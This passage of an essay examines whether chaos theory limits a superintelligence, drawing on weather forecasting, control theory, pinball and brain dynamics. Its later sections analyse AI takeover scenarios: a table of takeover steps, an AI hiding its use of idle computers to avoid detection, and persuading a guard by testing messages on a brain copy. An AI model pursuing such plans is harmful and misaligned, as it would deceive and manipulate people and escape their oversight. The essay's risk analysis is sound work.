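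Guinn's second argument is about planning and doesn't depend on chaos. The number of possible futures multiplies with every step, so looking further ahead soon takes a great deal of computation. To measure this, Guinn had the chess program Stockfish play itself to produce 100 half-finished games, then searched each position to different depths. The standard of comparison was a search of 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) positions, which took roughly four hours. A search of 2²³ positions was as likely to find one of the best moves as a search 128 times as large (2³⁰). Past a certain point, doubling the search changed the chosen move only about 5 percent of the time.

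But the test used Stockfish's own longer search as the standard, so it couldn't detect anything that Stockfish misjudges however long it searches. Guinn acknowledges that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by a different method, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, but replies that individual neural networks reach limits of their own. Perhaps they do, but the match still shows that when one way of thinking yields diminishing returns, a different way may do better.

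Small advantages can also matter a lot in a contest. Guinn calculates that a player who finds a better move 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games. Guinn adds that a machine able to foresee the stock market five seconds before anyone else could dominate trading. Those concessions are hard to reconcile with the reassuring conclusion, because a takeover is a contest, and a predictor with a horizon of 74 steps would have a considerable advantage over one with a horizon of 49.

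### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

People have tried harder to predict the weather than any other chaotic system, and in one respect it seems harder to predict than pinball. In the formula above, the horizon keeps growing as the starting error shrinks, even if slowly. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the atmosphere the horizon may stop growing altogether.

His reason was that air moves on every scale at once, from gusts to storm systems as wide as a continent, and errors grow faster on the smaller scales. Suppose, to invent some figures, that an error takes eight days to spread from storm systems to the whole hemisphere, four days to reach storm systems from something half as wide, two days to reach that size, one day for the step before, and so on. However small the error is at first, it ruins the forecast within 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 16 days. Removing errors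 from ever smaller scales extends the forecast by a day, then half a day, then a few hours, but never beyond 16 days in total.

Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, though many people use the name for any sensitivity to small changes. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), describe how it is thought to happen. Tiny errors grow extremely fast wherever moist air rises and forms clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the forecast has the clouds in the wrong places. Waves in the air carry the errors outward, and the Earth's rotation organises them into larger patterns. These keep growing, and after about two weeks even the largest features of the atmosphere are unpredictable.

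In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated the limit with two of the most detailed global weather models then available. In the main experiment, they ran a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ten times from each of six starting dates, varying the starting conditions slightly. When the differences were as large as the errors in real measurements, the forecasts took 10 to 12 days to diverge as far as they could. When the differences were a tenth of that size, the forecasts took 14 to 15 days.

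Forecasts for January 2016 show how two runs of the model can diverge. Northern Europe had a severe cold spell that month, and the model's 15-day forecast missed it. A second run, whose starting state differed from the first by far less than anyone could measure, put northern Europe slightly above its normal temperature and most of the United States in extreme cold.

Zhang and colleagues found that the growth of errors closely fitted the equation

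dε/d*t* = (αε + β)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The term αε is ordinary exponential growth, and (1 − ε) slows the growth as the error approaches its maximum. The important term is β, which stands for errors arriving from small scales. It doesn't depend on ε, so the error keeps growing at a steady rate even when it is almost zero. That is why a tenfold improvement in the starting data gains three to five days, while any further improvement might gain only hours or minutes.

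Small features become unpredictable much sooner. By the same estimates, those less than 200 km across become unpredictable within three days, and those less than 1,000 km across within ten. Forecasts can still improve, though. Useful forecasts of large-scale weather reached about 7 days ahead in the late 1980s and about 10 by 2018, and halving the errors in today's starting data would add roughly two more days.

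The two-week figure is an estimate from models, and Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh have criticised the methods behind it. Zhang's group answered them in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). Other experiments have put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. All of these limits are far short of a year, so the strong form of the assumption fails. If nobody can know a year ahead whether it will rain, nobody can predict in detail the events that depend on rain, such as a family's day, a battle, a harvest or a delayed flight.

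### What AI has done to the horizon

Forecasters have tried AI on this problem, so we can check how it affected the limit. Traditional forecasts solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. The newer models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, usually in steps of 6 to 24 hours. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures with a tiny fraction of the computation. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained AI model can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

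Neural networks have learned to forecast the weather from a few decades of data, which some people had argued chaos would make impossible. One older estimate, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite, was that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks need far less data because they learn a general rule from all the days together. The limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast is a separate matter.

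In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared the AI model Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model, to test whether the AI model had escaped that limit. They ran each model from several starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement errors. The differences grew very rapidly within three hours in ICON, but in Pangu-Weather they grew no faster than large errors do. After three days, Pangu-Weather's forecasts differed from each other about 100,000 times less than they should have, on a measure based on the square of the wind speed.

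Selz and Craig think a mistake in Pangu-Weather makes it look as if better instruments could extend forecasts indefinitely. The model mostly agreed with ICON when errors were the size of today's, so the mistake does little harm to everyday forecasts. In 2026, Selz and Craig tested six AI models and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Small errors did grow quickly in some, but only because of numerical noise, and with some models the result depended on the kind of processor used. Chen and colleagues found that four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly.

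Hassanzadeh and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The records used for training leave out small, fast motions, so the networks learn how those motions affect large-scale weather on average, but not how quickly they amplify errors. They tested this on an artificial atmosphere devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. When the training data included all the variables at short intervals, the networks showed something very like a butterfly effect, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

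Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps stays useful for 9.3 days, while the one that forecasts in 1-hour steps stays useful for only 2.0. AI forecasters seem to do well partly because they ignore detail they couldn't have predicted anyway. A superintelligence would presumably do the same, because tracking every gust wouldn't improve its forecasts.

By that measure, AI has not extended the horizon for day-to-day weather, though its forecasts within that horizon take less computing and are often more accurate. ECMWF's physics-based model had already achieved a useful range of about nine days by 2018. Many of the AI models run into trouble beyond 15 days. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine leading models for a simulated year. Some became numerically unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions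 and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

AI has made more progress forecasting slow patterns several weeks ahead. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and beat them on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 10,000 years of weather generated by another AI model. It can forecast weeks ahead in a single step, and it did about as well as ECMWF's system.

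A third approach is to correct the forecasts of existing models. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) reports a gain of two to eight days in forecasting the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a large, slow-moving tropical disturbance that affects weather around the world. These extensions help a farmer who wants to know whether next month will be wetter than usual, but they don't make it possible to predict whether it will rain on a particular day that month.

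### Thirty days, with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) provides the best evidence that the limit on weather prediction might be longer than two weeks. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to test whether any starting state would have led it to forecast the weather that followed. They ran a forecast, compared it with the real outcome, calculated how to adjust the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.

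They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, and the adjustments cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and better than chance for 33. The longer runs needed calculations with more decimal places because, as chaos would lead one to expect, the adjustments needed past 14 days were too fine for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

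The method works backward from a known outcome to find the starting state, so nobody can use it to forecast. But Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have matched the real weather for a month. They suggest that the growth of small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large scales. If so, the absence of a butterfly effect in AI models would be less of a defect than Selz and Craig believe.

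The adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's own faults, or fit only one month of weather. To check, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from the same adjusted starting states. The adjustments reduced error at four days by 62 percent in GraphCast but only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, so much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

A year later, Vonich and Hakim found a stronger reason for doubt. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. Changing the model with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, equal to a quarter of one percent of the number it contains, also cut the error at ten days by 86 percent. If correcting the data and altering the model both give the same improvement, you can't tell from the improvement which of them was at fault. Vonich and Hakim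 now say they are less sure that their earlier result points to a longer limit.

Some of the correction was probably genuine. Accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts raised the benefit to Pangu-Weather over ten days from 14 to 21 percent. So the limit for predicting large-scale weather may well be somewhat longer than two weeks. But a superintelligence would still have to find the right starting state without knowing what happens next, and nobody has shown how to do that.

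### What stays predictable

Chaos limits prediction on very different timescales in different systems. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but their Lyapunov time is around five million years, so by the formula an error of 1 km in the Earth's position would take about 70 million years to grow to a million kilometres. A molecule of air collides with others several billion times a second, and each collision multiplies an error more than a hundredfold, because the gaps between molecules are so much wider than the molecules themselves. Anyone trying to predict the molecule's path would lose track of it within about a billionth of a second, even if Laplace was right that the path is as fixed as a planet's.

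Most engineered objects aren't chaotic in normal use, because their designers made them so that errors shrink. A bridge that sways in a gust settles back to where it was. Each stage of a digital circuit pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards one of two standard levels, so a chip can carry out billions of steps without errors adding up. A superintelligence could therefore predict a well-designed machine far ahead, at least until something wore out or somebody interfered with it.

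Averages are often predictable in chaotic systems too. If we change the 1.9 in Guinn's rule to 2, we can work out the long-run statistics exactly. An error now doubles at each step on average, so nobody could use a realistic starting measurement to predict where the sequence will be after 200 steps. Yet for almost any starting value, the sequence will spend exactly one third of its time above 1 in the long run. Heninger and Johnson expect a superintelligence to be better than we are at finding such statistics.

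Knowing only the statistics can be enough to make a profit. A casino can't predict where the roulette ball will land, and it loses a single one-euro bet on red almost half the time. After 10,000 such bets on a wheel with one zero, it can expect to be about 270 euros ahead, with roughly a one in 300 chance of having lost money. But the casino can rely on averages only because it plays many times, so they don't help a plan that depends on how one particular storm turns out.

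Sometimes the statistics are unpredictable as well. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways this can happen. In one, a chaotic system can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, depending on how it starts. For example, a pinball board might have two chambers, and the ball falls into one of them early on and never gets out. If the chambers have different layouts, we can't infer the average number of bounces in one from the average in the other, and predicting which chamber the ball will enter may be as hard as predicting its path. We could learn the odds of each chamber from enough launches, but we couldn't do that for something that happens only once, such as the history of a civilisation.

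In other systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. If something chaotic under the board kept shifting the disks, the averages from last month's games would be wrong for this month's, and collecting more data from last month wouldn't correct them. A predictor may also have no record of the events that matter most. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI weather models, though accurate, struggle to forecast extremes more severe than any in their training data.

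Heninger and Johnson say that a few patterns can persist even in these systems. In a turbulent fluid, for example, one can predict how much energy goes into large swirls and how much into small ones, but not where any swirl will be. They think a superintelligence might discover similar patterns that people have missed.

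## Controlling a system that cannot be predicted far ahead

The limits on forecasting pinball and the weather apply to someone who observes a system once and then leaves it alone. The main reply to the chaos argument is that an agent with goals would rarely do that. It could keep correcting the system, avoid the parts it couldn't predict, or rebuild the system so that those parts no longer mattered.

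Feedback control means correcting as you go, as a thermostat does. The controller measures the error, acts to reduce it, and measures again, so it only needs a forecast for the short time until the next measurement.

On the idealized pinball table, each bounce multiplies an error about fivefold. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm after every second bounce, and a magnet nudges it back towards its intended path. Two bounces multiply the error by 25, to 2.5 mm, and the next nudge reduces it to 0.1 mm again, so the error never exceeds 2.5 mm, however long the game lasts. Without these corrections, keeping the ball on a chosen path for 100 bounces would require aiming it to within roughly 10⁻⁷² m, which is impossible.

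The writer Gwern observes, in a comment in the online discussion *you can't predict a game of pinball*, that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. On the pinball table, for example, a ball moving at 1 metre per second bounces 20 times a second. A magnet that acted after every bounce would have to turn the ball's path by only about half a degree, while one that acted after every second bounce would have to turn it by about three degrees. A person with a reaction time of a fifth of a second could act only after every fourth bounce. By then an error of 0.1 mm would have grown to 6 cm, and the ball would have missed a disk.

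### How much a controller has to know

The data-rate theorem in control theory gives the minimum information that feedback needs. If errors grow by a factor *a* at each step, the controller must receive more than log₂ *a* bits per step. For pinball, the threshold is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per bounce.

To see why, suppose the controller knows only that the ball is somewhere in an interval 1 mm wide. After a bounce, the interval is 5 mm wide. To narrow it to 1 mm again, the controller needs log₂ 5 bits of information to identify which fifth contains the ball. If it gets less than that per bounce, the interval keeps getting wider, whatever the controller does.

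*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) makes this more precise for a simple system with random disturbances. If the controller receives one message from a fixed set at each step, the set needs at least one more message than the whole-number part of *a*. When *a* is 5, the set needs six messages, or about 2.6 bits per step, because five would leave no margin for new disturbances.

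These are tiny amounts of information. At 20 bounces a second, 2.3 bits per bounce comes to 46 bits a second, about what someone produces by typing 60 words a minute. A system that is unstable in several directions needs more, because the information required depends on the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors in all those directions. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) gives the rule in this form and warns that it doesn't automatically carry over to nonlinear systems. Pinball is nonlinear, so 2.3 bits is a guide that holds only while errors are small.

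The theorem supports both sides of the dispute. The information needed per step doesn't increase with the length of the game, so a controller that gets enough information at each step can keep a system under control indefinitely, even if nobody could forecast that system a second ahead. But the minimum applies to every controller, however intelligent, and it adds up across all the directions in which the system is unstable. For something like the atmosphere, which is unstable in an enormous number of directions, the minimum would be enormous too.

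### Steering chaos with small pushes

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that very small pushes can be enough to control a chaotic system. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a review, explains that such a system typically has infinitely many repeating paths it could follow. Each path is unstable, so the system never stays on one for long, but it keeps passing close to them. The controller picks a path, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes small adjustments to keep the system there.

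*Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) applies the method to a rule much like Guinn's, in which each number *x* is followed by

μ*x*(1 − *x*), with μ = 3.9.

The sequence jumps about chaotically, but one value, about 0.7436, would repeat forever if the sequence hit it exactly. Close to that value, each step multiplies the error by −1.9. Suppose *x* is 0.001 too high. Without a correction, the next number will be 0.0019 too low, and the one after that about 0.0036 too high. But if the controller raises μ by 0.01, or about a quarter of one percent, for a single step, the next number will be within 0.00001 of the repeating value, which removes 99 percent of the error.

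The drawback is that the controller has to wait. If it can't change μ by more than 0.01, it can do nothing until *x* comes within 0.001 of the target, which will probably take hundreds of steps. *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* points out that noise can also throw the system far off the path in occasional bursts, after which the controller has to wait again. The controller is also limited to paths that the system already has.

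Experimenters have nevertheless used the method on a magnetic ribbon, an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies it to keeping a spacecraft near a point that trails the Moon by 60 degrees along its orbit.

In these cases chaos helps the controller, because small pushes can move a chaotic system onto any of many different cycles but hardly change a system that has settled into a stable one. Gwern also argues that sensitivity is "conserved", meaning that a system that is extremely sensitive at some points must be extremely insensitive elsewhere, so a controller need only keep it away from the sensitive points. This isn't true in general. On the idealized pinball table, every bounce multiplies the error at least fivefold, so there is no insensitive region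 where a controller could keep the ball.

Gwern also argues that if a butterfly's flap can cause a hurricane, another flap somewhere must be able to stop one. Perhaps it can, but choosing the right flap would require forecasting the hurricane weeks ahead, including the effects of all the other butterflies. The small pushes in the laboratory work because somebody measures the system again after each one.

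### Holding a plasma in place

Gwern's best example is the tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnets to hold a ring of extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from its walls. Many tokamaks stretch the plasma vertically, which improves performance but makes the plasma liable to shoot up or down.

*Praxist* (2026), which uses plasma control as a test problem for AI, gives figures for a simulated reactor resembling MAST Upgrade in England. Without control, an error in the plasma's vertical position grows exponentially at 417 to 470 per second, in line with the 380 to 500 measured on the real machine. At 450 per second, the error doubles every 1.5 milliseconds and grows a thousandfold in about 15. Keeping the plasma in place for one second without control would require setting its starting position to about one part in 10¹⁹⁵. The controller acts about every half millisecond, in which time the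 error grows by only a quarter.

The controllers don't have to be very sophisticated. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes an AI controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator. It was then used on a real reactor in China, where it held the plasma's vertical position steady in more than ten runs for as long as it was active. In the simulator, it was about as accurate as the standard method but put less demand on the magnets. The standard method is a simple formula based on the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Control was possible in both cases because the magnets were strong and fast enough.

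But the example shows less about chaos than Gwern suggests. The vertical drift is a simple instability, so a controller can measure it and push against it directly. The turbulence inside the plasma is much more complicated, and no one steers its individual swirls. Of the two standard controllers that *Praxist* uses for comparison, one regulates only nine quantities and the other only six, such as the plasma's position, shape and current. Engineers also designed the whole reactor to be controlled, with sensors and coils where the controller needs them. An AI trying to steer an army or an economy would have to use whatever means of control people had already put there, or persuade people to add more.

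### Avoiding chaos or removing it

Good pinball players control the ball without trying to predict 12 bounces. Heninger (2023) explains in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that professionals usually catch the ball on a flipper, then send it up a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns it to the flippers. They earn most of their points where the ball's motion is predictable and keep it away from the three disks. Heninger guesses that some machines release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

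Heninger nevertheless concludes that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Gwern objects that the professionals have such a strategy, and that some of them can play for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to continue. Gwern is right about this. The 12-bounce limit applies to forecasting the ball's path among the disks, and it doesn't cap the score. It would matter if the rules forced players to keep the ball among the disks, as they do in Heninger's idealized version.

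An agent that cared only about the score might break the rules in ways that chaos would not prevent. Gwern suggests moving the ball with a magnet from outside, opening the back of the machine and reprogramming it, or faking a photograph of the scoreboard.

You can also remove the chaos. A double pendulum, with one rod hanging from the end of another, is a classic chaotic system. But according to *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, vibrating it fast enough makes it stand upright and stay there. The sums are simpler for a single pendulum, which stays upright if

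*a*²ω² > 2*gl*,

where *a* is how far the pivot moves to either side of its central position, ω is how fast it vibrates in radians per second, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *l* is the pendulum's length. A pendulum 10 cm long, with its pivot moving up and down by 1 cm each way, needs about 22 vibrations a second. The motor doesn't have to know where the pendulum is. This doesn't violate the data-rate theorem, because the vibration changes the system so that errors shrink instead of growing.

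Heninger and Johnson accept much of this. Their AI Impacts page about safety arguments gives three reasons why the chaos argument may be weaker than it looks. Many systems that people care about have so many variables that it is hard to prove whether they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant to their goals. A controller can sometimes choose which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. Heninger and Johnson conclude that fewer systems are truly unpredictable than are chaotic, and that someone has to check each case. Fluids are among the hardest to control because engineers can't fully constrain their motion, as they can with a solid object by running it on a track.

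### Whether the chaos argument proves too much

The post about the double pendulum also gives a more general reply to the chaos argument, which it reduces to a few steps: plans require prediction, chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, so anyone can plan only to a limited extent, and therefore superintelligence is impossible. The chaos argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would show that humans are impossible, yet humans exist and have cured diseases and landed on the Moon.

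This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes ambitious plans hopeless. The Apollo astronauts reached the Moon partly because navigators kept measuring the spacecraft's course and correcting it. But it doesn't answer the more careful claim that, beyond some point, extra intelligence makes little difference. Humans' success at planning in a chaotic world doesn't show how much better a smarter planner could do. People also do very well at tic-tac-toe, where there is no room to do better. Heninger and Johnson make only the more careful claim, and only about particular tasks.

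According to the post, the two sides disagree mainly about how much useful regularity in the world people have yet to find. If we had already used it all, then on this view an AI attempting a takeover would sooner or later have to predict something chaotic. The post argues that it would be very hard to show that little regularity remains, because the argument would have to allow for all the progress we expect people to make anyway and rule out every way of getting round a chaotic system or altering it. Without such an argument, in the author's view, there is no principled reason to be confident that little is left.

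Some fields clearly had a great deal left to discover. AlphaFold 2 found regularities in proteins that people had missed for decades. More recently, OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) by Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale. Solving it took impressive reasoning, but the solution doesn't extend weather forecasts by even a day.

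In other fields, new regularities have become harder to find. Mukunda cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This supports the skeptic less than it seems to, because chips did keep improving, and an 18-fold increase would matter little to a company that could run a million AI researchers, unless something other than researchers was holding up the work.

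A bigger problem with the question is its focus on the total amount of undiscovered regularity. An AI planning a takeover would need regularities that lead to power, that it could find before its opponents did, and that it could exploit with the equipment it had. Not knowing how much remains is no reason to expect regularities that meet these conditions.

However, an AI might not need any new regularities. A commenter in the pinball discussion imagines a player who is only as good as the best human but never gets tired and can play at several tables at once. This player would win almost every competition without knowing anything new about pinball. So even if people had already discovered everything useful, chaos wouldn't rule out a takeover.

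### What feedback needs

Critics can accept this and still reply that feedback requires equipment and access. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller must be able to push the system in the same ways as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and it must do so in less than the Lyapunov time, before the error grows too large. It therefore needs sensors, actuators (magnets, motors or anything else that can push), and access to the system for as long as control has to last.

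The post on chaos attributes the line "What we cannot predict, we shall control" to von Neumann, who according to Gwern was talking about weather forecasting. Satellites now measure the atmosphere constantly and forecasters understand its physics well, but nobody can turn a hurricane around, largely because nobody can push on enough air in enough places. AI Impacts gives cloud seeding as an example of partial control, and notes that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their inputs every day. Gwern suggests using tax and insurance policy to discourage people from living on exposed coasts. That might well reduce the damage, but it would take decades and require a legislature's help.

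Mukunda makes the same objection using the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where some of the world's best physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for just 4 percent of the project's cost of almost two billion dollars. The plants that made uranium and plutonium took 80 percent. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Brilliant design wasn't enough, but it was necessary despite its small share of the cost, since the plants would have been useless for making a bomb without it.

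Mukunda also argues that intelligence is most valuable where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics, and worth less where results take years, as in curing cancer. This is plausible, but less reassuring about takeover than Mukunda suggests. Someone trying to break into a computer learns very quickly whether the attempt worked, and someone trying to persuade a stranger by email may get an answer within minutes. Mukunda's own example of the Wright brothers suggests that fast testing can make up for having fewer resources. They beat Samuel Langley, who had government money and an engine four times as powerful, by testing as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and building an aircraft that the pilot could constantly correct. They needed equipment, but much less than Langley had.

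Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a reasoning agent faces important limits in improving its predictions through self-modification alone, and concludes that fears of a superintelligence destroying humanity are misplaced. But the argument doesn't cover an agent that can also improve by taking new measurements and acting on them, so the important question is again what the agent has access to.

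Access often depends on other people. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you, and much less from brilliant scheming. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. But Patel doesn't think this makes AI harmless. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal ways businesses do, which would give AI systems access without a secret plot.

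One skeptic in the pinball discussion compares the problem to a game of Go in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. With enough of them, an average player could beat a perfect one. The skeptic concludes that we can control AI by controlling its "fuel supply", meaning the information and actuators it can get. Another commenter replies that people who aren't worried about AI are giving it as many stones as they can. This commenter accepts that the stones matter, which means the danger depends partly on what people choose to give AI.

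People can also work out what a controller is doing and change their behavior to resist it, which a plasma cannot do, so a controller that was fast enough for the plasma may be too slow for people. Readers of the newsletter Understanding AI debate a small example. One suggests that an AI could run itself on idle capacity in other people's computers. Another replies that heavy use would cause heat, fan noise and electricity consumption, and that enough people would notice. The AI could use less of each machine to avoid detection, but it would then get less computing done.

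### Which steps allow a second try

People therefore now argue about what an AI could measure, what it could move, and how many attempts it would get, rather than how intelligent it could be. These differ from one step of a takeover to another.

| Step | Can the AI correct its mistakes? | What limits its attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules or machines | Yes, after each test | Time, money and access to a laboratory |
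| Breaking into computers | Usually, because failures are quick and informative | Defenders who notice and fix the weakness |
| Recruiting human helpers | Yes, by trying someone else | The chance that somebody reports it |
| Gaining money, trust and official authority | Yes, over months or years | Discovery of a serious deception |
| Attacking openly | Only while the attack is under way | Survivors who can fight back or shut it down |
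| Reshaping the world once resistance has ended | Yes | Very little |

Most of these steps allow repeated correction, which supports the weak form of the claim. If each attempt has an even chance of working, an AI that can make ten independent attempts has only about a one in a thousand chance of failing every time. But the steps that need secrecy aren't independent. Someone who discovered an AI recruiting helpers might also search its laboratory orders and bank accounts, so a single mistake could stop several steps at once.

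The open attack is the clearest case of a step that has to work the first time, unless the AI is already so strong that it could recover from a failure. The AI could adjust during the attack, so it wouldn't have to plan every detail in advance. NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012 using a rocket-powered crane that engineers could not test as a complete system on Earth. The landing worked the first time because they had tested the parts separately, understood the physics, and built the craft to measure its height and speed and correct them on the way down.

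An AI could prepare for some parts of an attack in the same way, by testing its machines and rehearsing in simulations. It would have much more trouble testing how governments and armies would respond, because a realistic test might alert them. The gradual route that Patel describes avoids most of this difficulty. Firms run by AI could openly make mistakes, lose money and try again, and people might keep giving them more to run.

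## Whether people can be predicted well enough to manipulate

Recruiting helpers, winning trust and gaining authority all depend on how people respond. In some takeover scenarios, the AI must predict how one particular person will respond, such as a guard who might release it from confinement. In others, it only needs any one of many people to agree, which takes much less foresight.

### Chaos in the brain

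Heninger and Johnson argue that no one could predict a particular person very well, because parts of the brain are chaotic. Their AI Impacts page *Chaos in Humans* sets out the evidence, largely following Korn and Faure's 2003 review of experiments.

The evidence of chaos is strongest for single neurons and small groups of them. The equations that describe the giant nerve fibre of the squid allow steady, regular or chaotic firing. Experiments on the fibre show similar behaviour, though some used electrical or chemical conditions that never occur in a living squid. In one small network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the neurons' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

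Sense organs can switch in and out of chaos. If a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes a second the response repeats only every two flashes, above 12 only every four, and above 15 it is chaotic. In rabbits, the neurons that handle smell normally fire chaotically, but when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned, they settle into a regular rhythm specific to that smell.

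The evidence is much weaker for the whole brain. Each scalp electrode records millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but that rate may not apply to the brain activity behind normal decisions.

Heninger and Johnson conclude that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. But they treat the time an error takes to double as the time until the forecast fails. An error of one part in a million has to double about 20 times before it swamps the forecast, which would take 6 to 10 seconds at the rate seen in seizures and a fifth of a second or less at the rate seen in the guinea pig neurons. The correction makes little practical difference, since predicting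 someone's exact thoughts ten seconds ahead isn't much more useful for a plan than predicting them one second ahead.

More importantly, people's behaviour can be predictable even when the firing of their neurons is not. Two copies of a brain might soon have neurons firing at quite different times, yet both would refuse to give a stranger their bank password. Heninger and Johnson accept this, and call the claim that nothing about people's long-term behaviour is predictable "clearly false". They suggest that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at the time, or that the chaos may have stable statistics. They also point out that people can predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, because their brains are built alike, an advantage an AI might not have.

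Heninger and Johnson leave open whether the brain amplifies uncertainty from the atomic scale. If the errors average out at some intermediate scale, a person's unpredictability would come mainly from their surroundings, which somebody else might control. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that atomic uncertainty is amplified in some parts of the brain some of the time, but they haven't shown that it affects decisions. The brain's chaos may also have usable statistics. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis in which chaos helps the brain estimate probabilities, such as where an object is likely to be. Chaos could hardly do that if its statistics were unpredictable.

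### Copying a brain

Heninger and Johnson's argument counts most directly against the idea that an AI could persuade someone by first testing its messages on a copy of their brain. They write on another AI Impacts page that this kind of persuasion is impossible if nobody can emulate a whole brain.

But the copy could be useful even if its behavior diverged from the original's. Suppose the AI ran it 1,000 times with message A and 1,000 times with message B, adding tiny random differences each time, and the copy agreed to A on 300 runs and to B on 600. The AI still couldn't predict what the person would do, but it would know to send B. Weather forecasters similarly run a model from many slightly different starting states. Heninger and Johnson accept that a copy might produce such statistics, but warn that these may change chaotically too. They may also change for ordinary reasons, since a copy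 made on Monday wouldn't reflect an argument the person had on Tuesday.

The practical obstacles are more serious at present. Researchers have known all the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. Yet *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes simulations of the worm's whole brain as a recent achievement, still imperfect and limited to a few behaviours. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes more success with parts of larger brains. Fruit flies have far more neurons, but models based on a map of the adult fly's brain have correctly predicted what circuits for feeding and grooming do. The report also describes accurate models of some circuits in young zebrafish, such as one that controls eye movements. For mice and humans, whole-brain emulation was at most a proof of concept as of October 2025.

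A superintelligence might speed this work up enormously, but it would still need the data. Researchers make these maps by cutting a dead brain into extremely thin slices and imaging each one. To copy the keeper's brain while he still had the keys, an AI would need to get him into a scanner and image his living brain in comparable detail. Nobody knows how to scan a living brain that closely.

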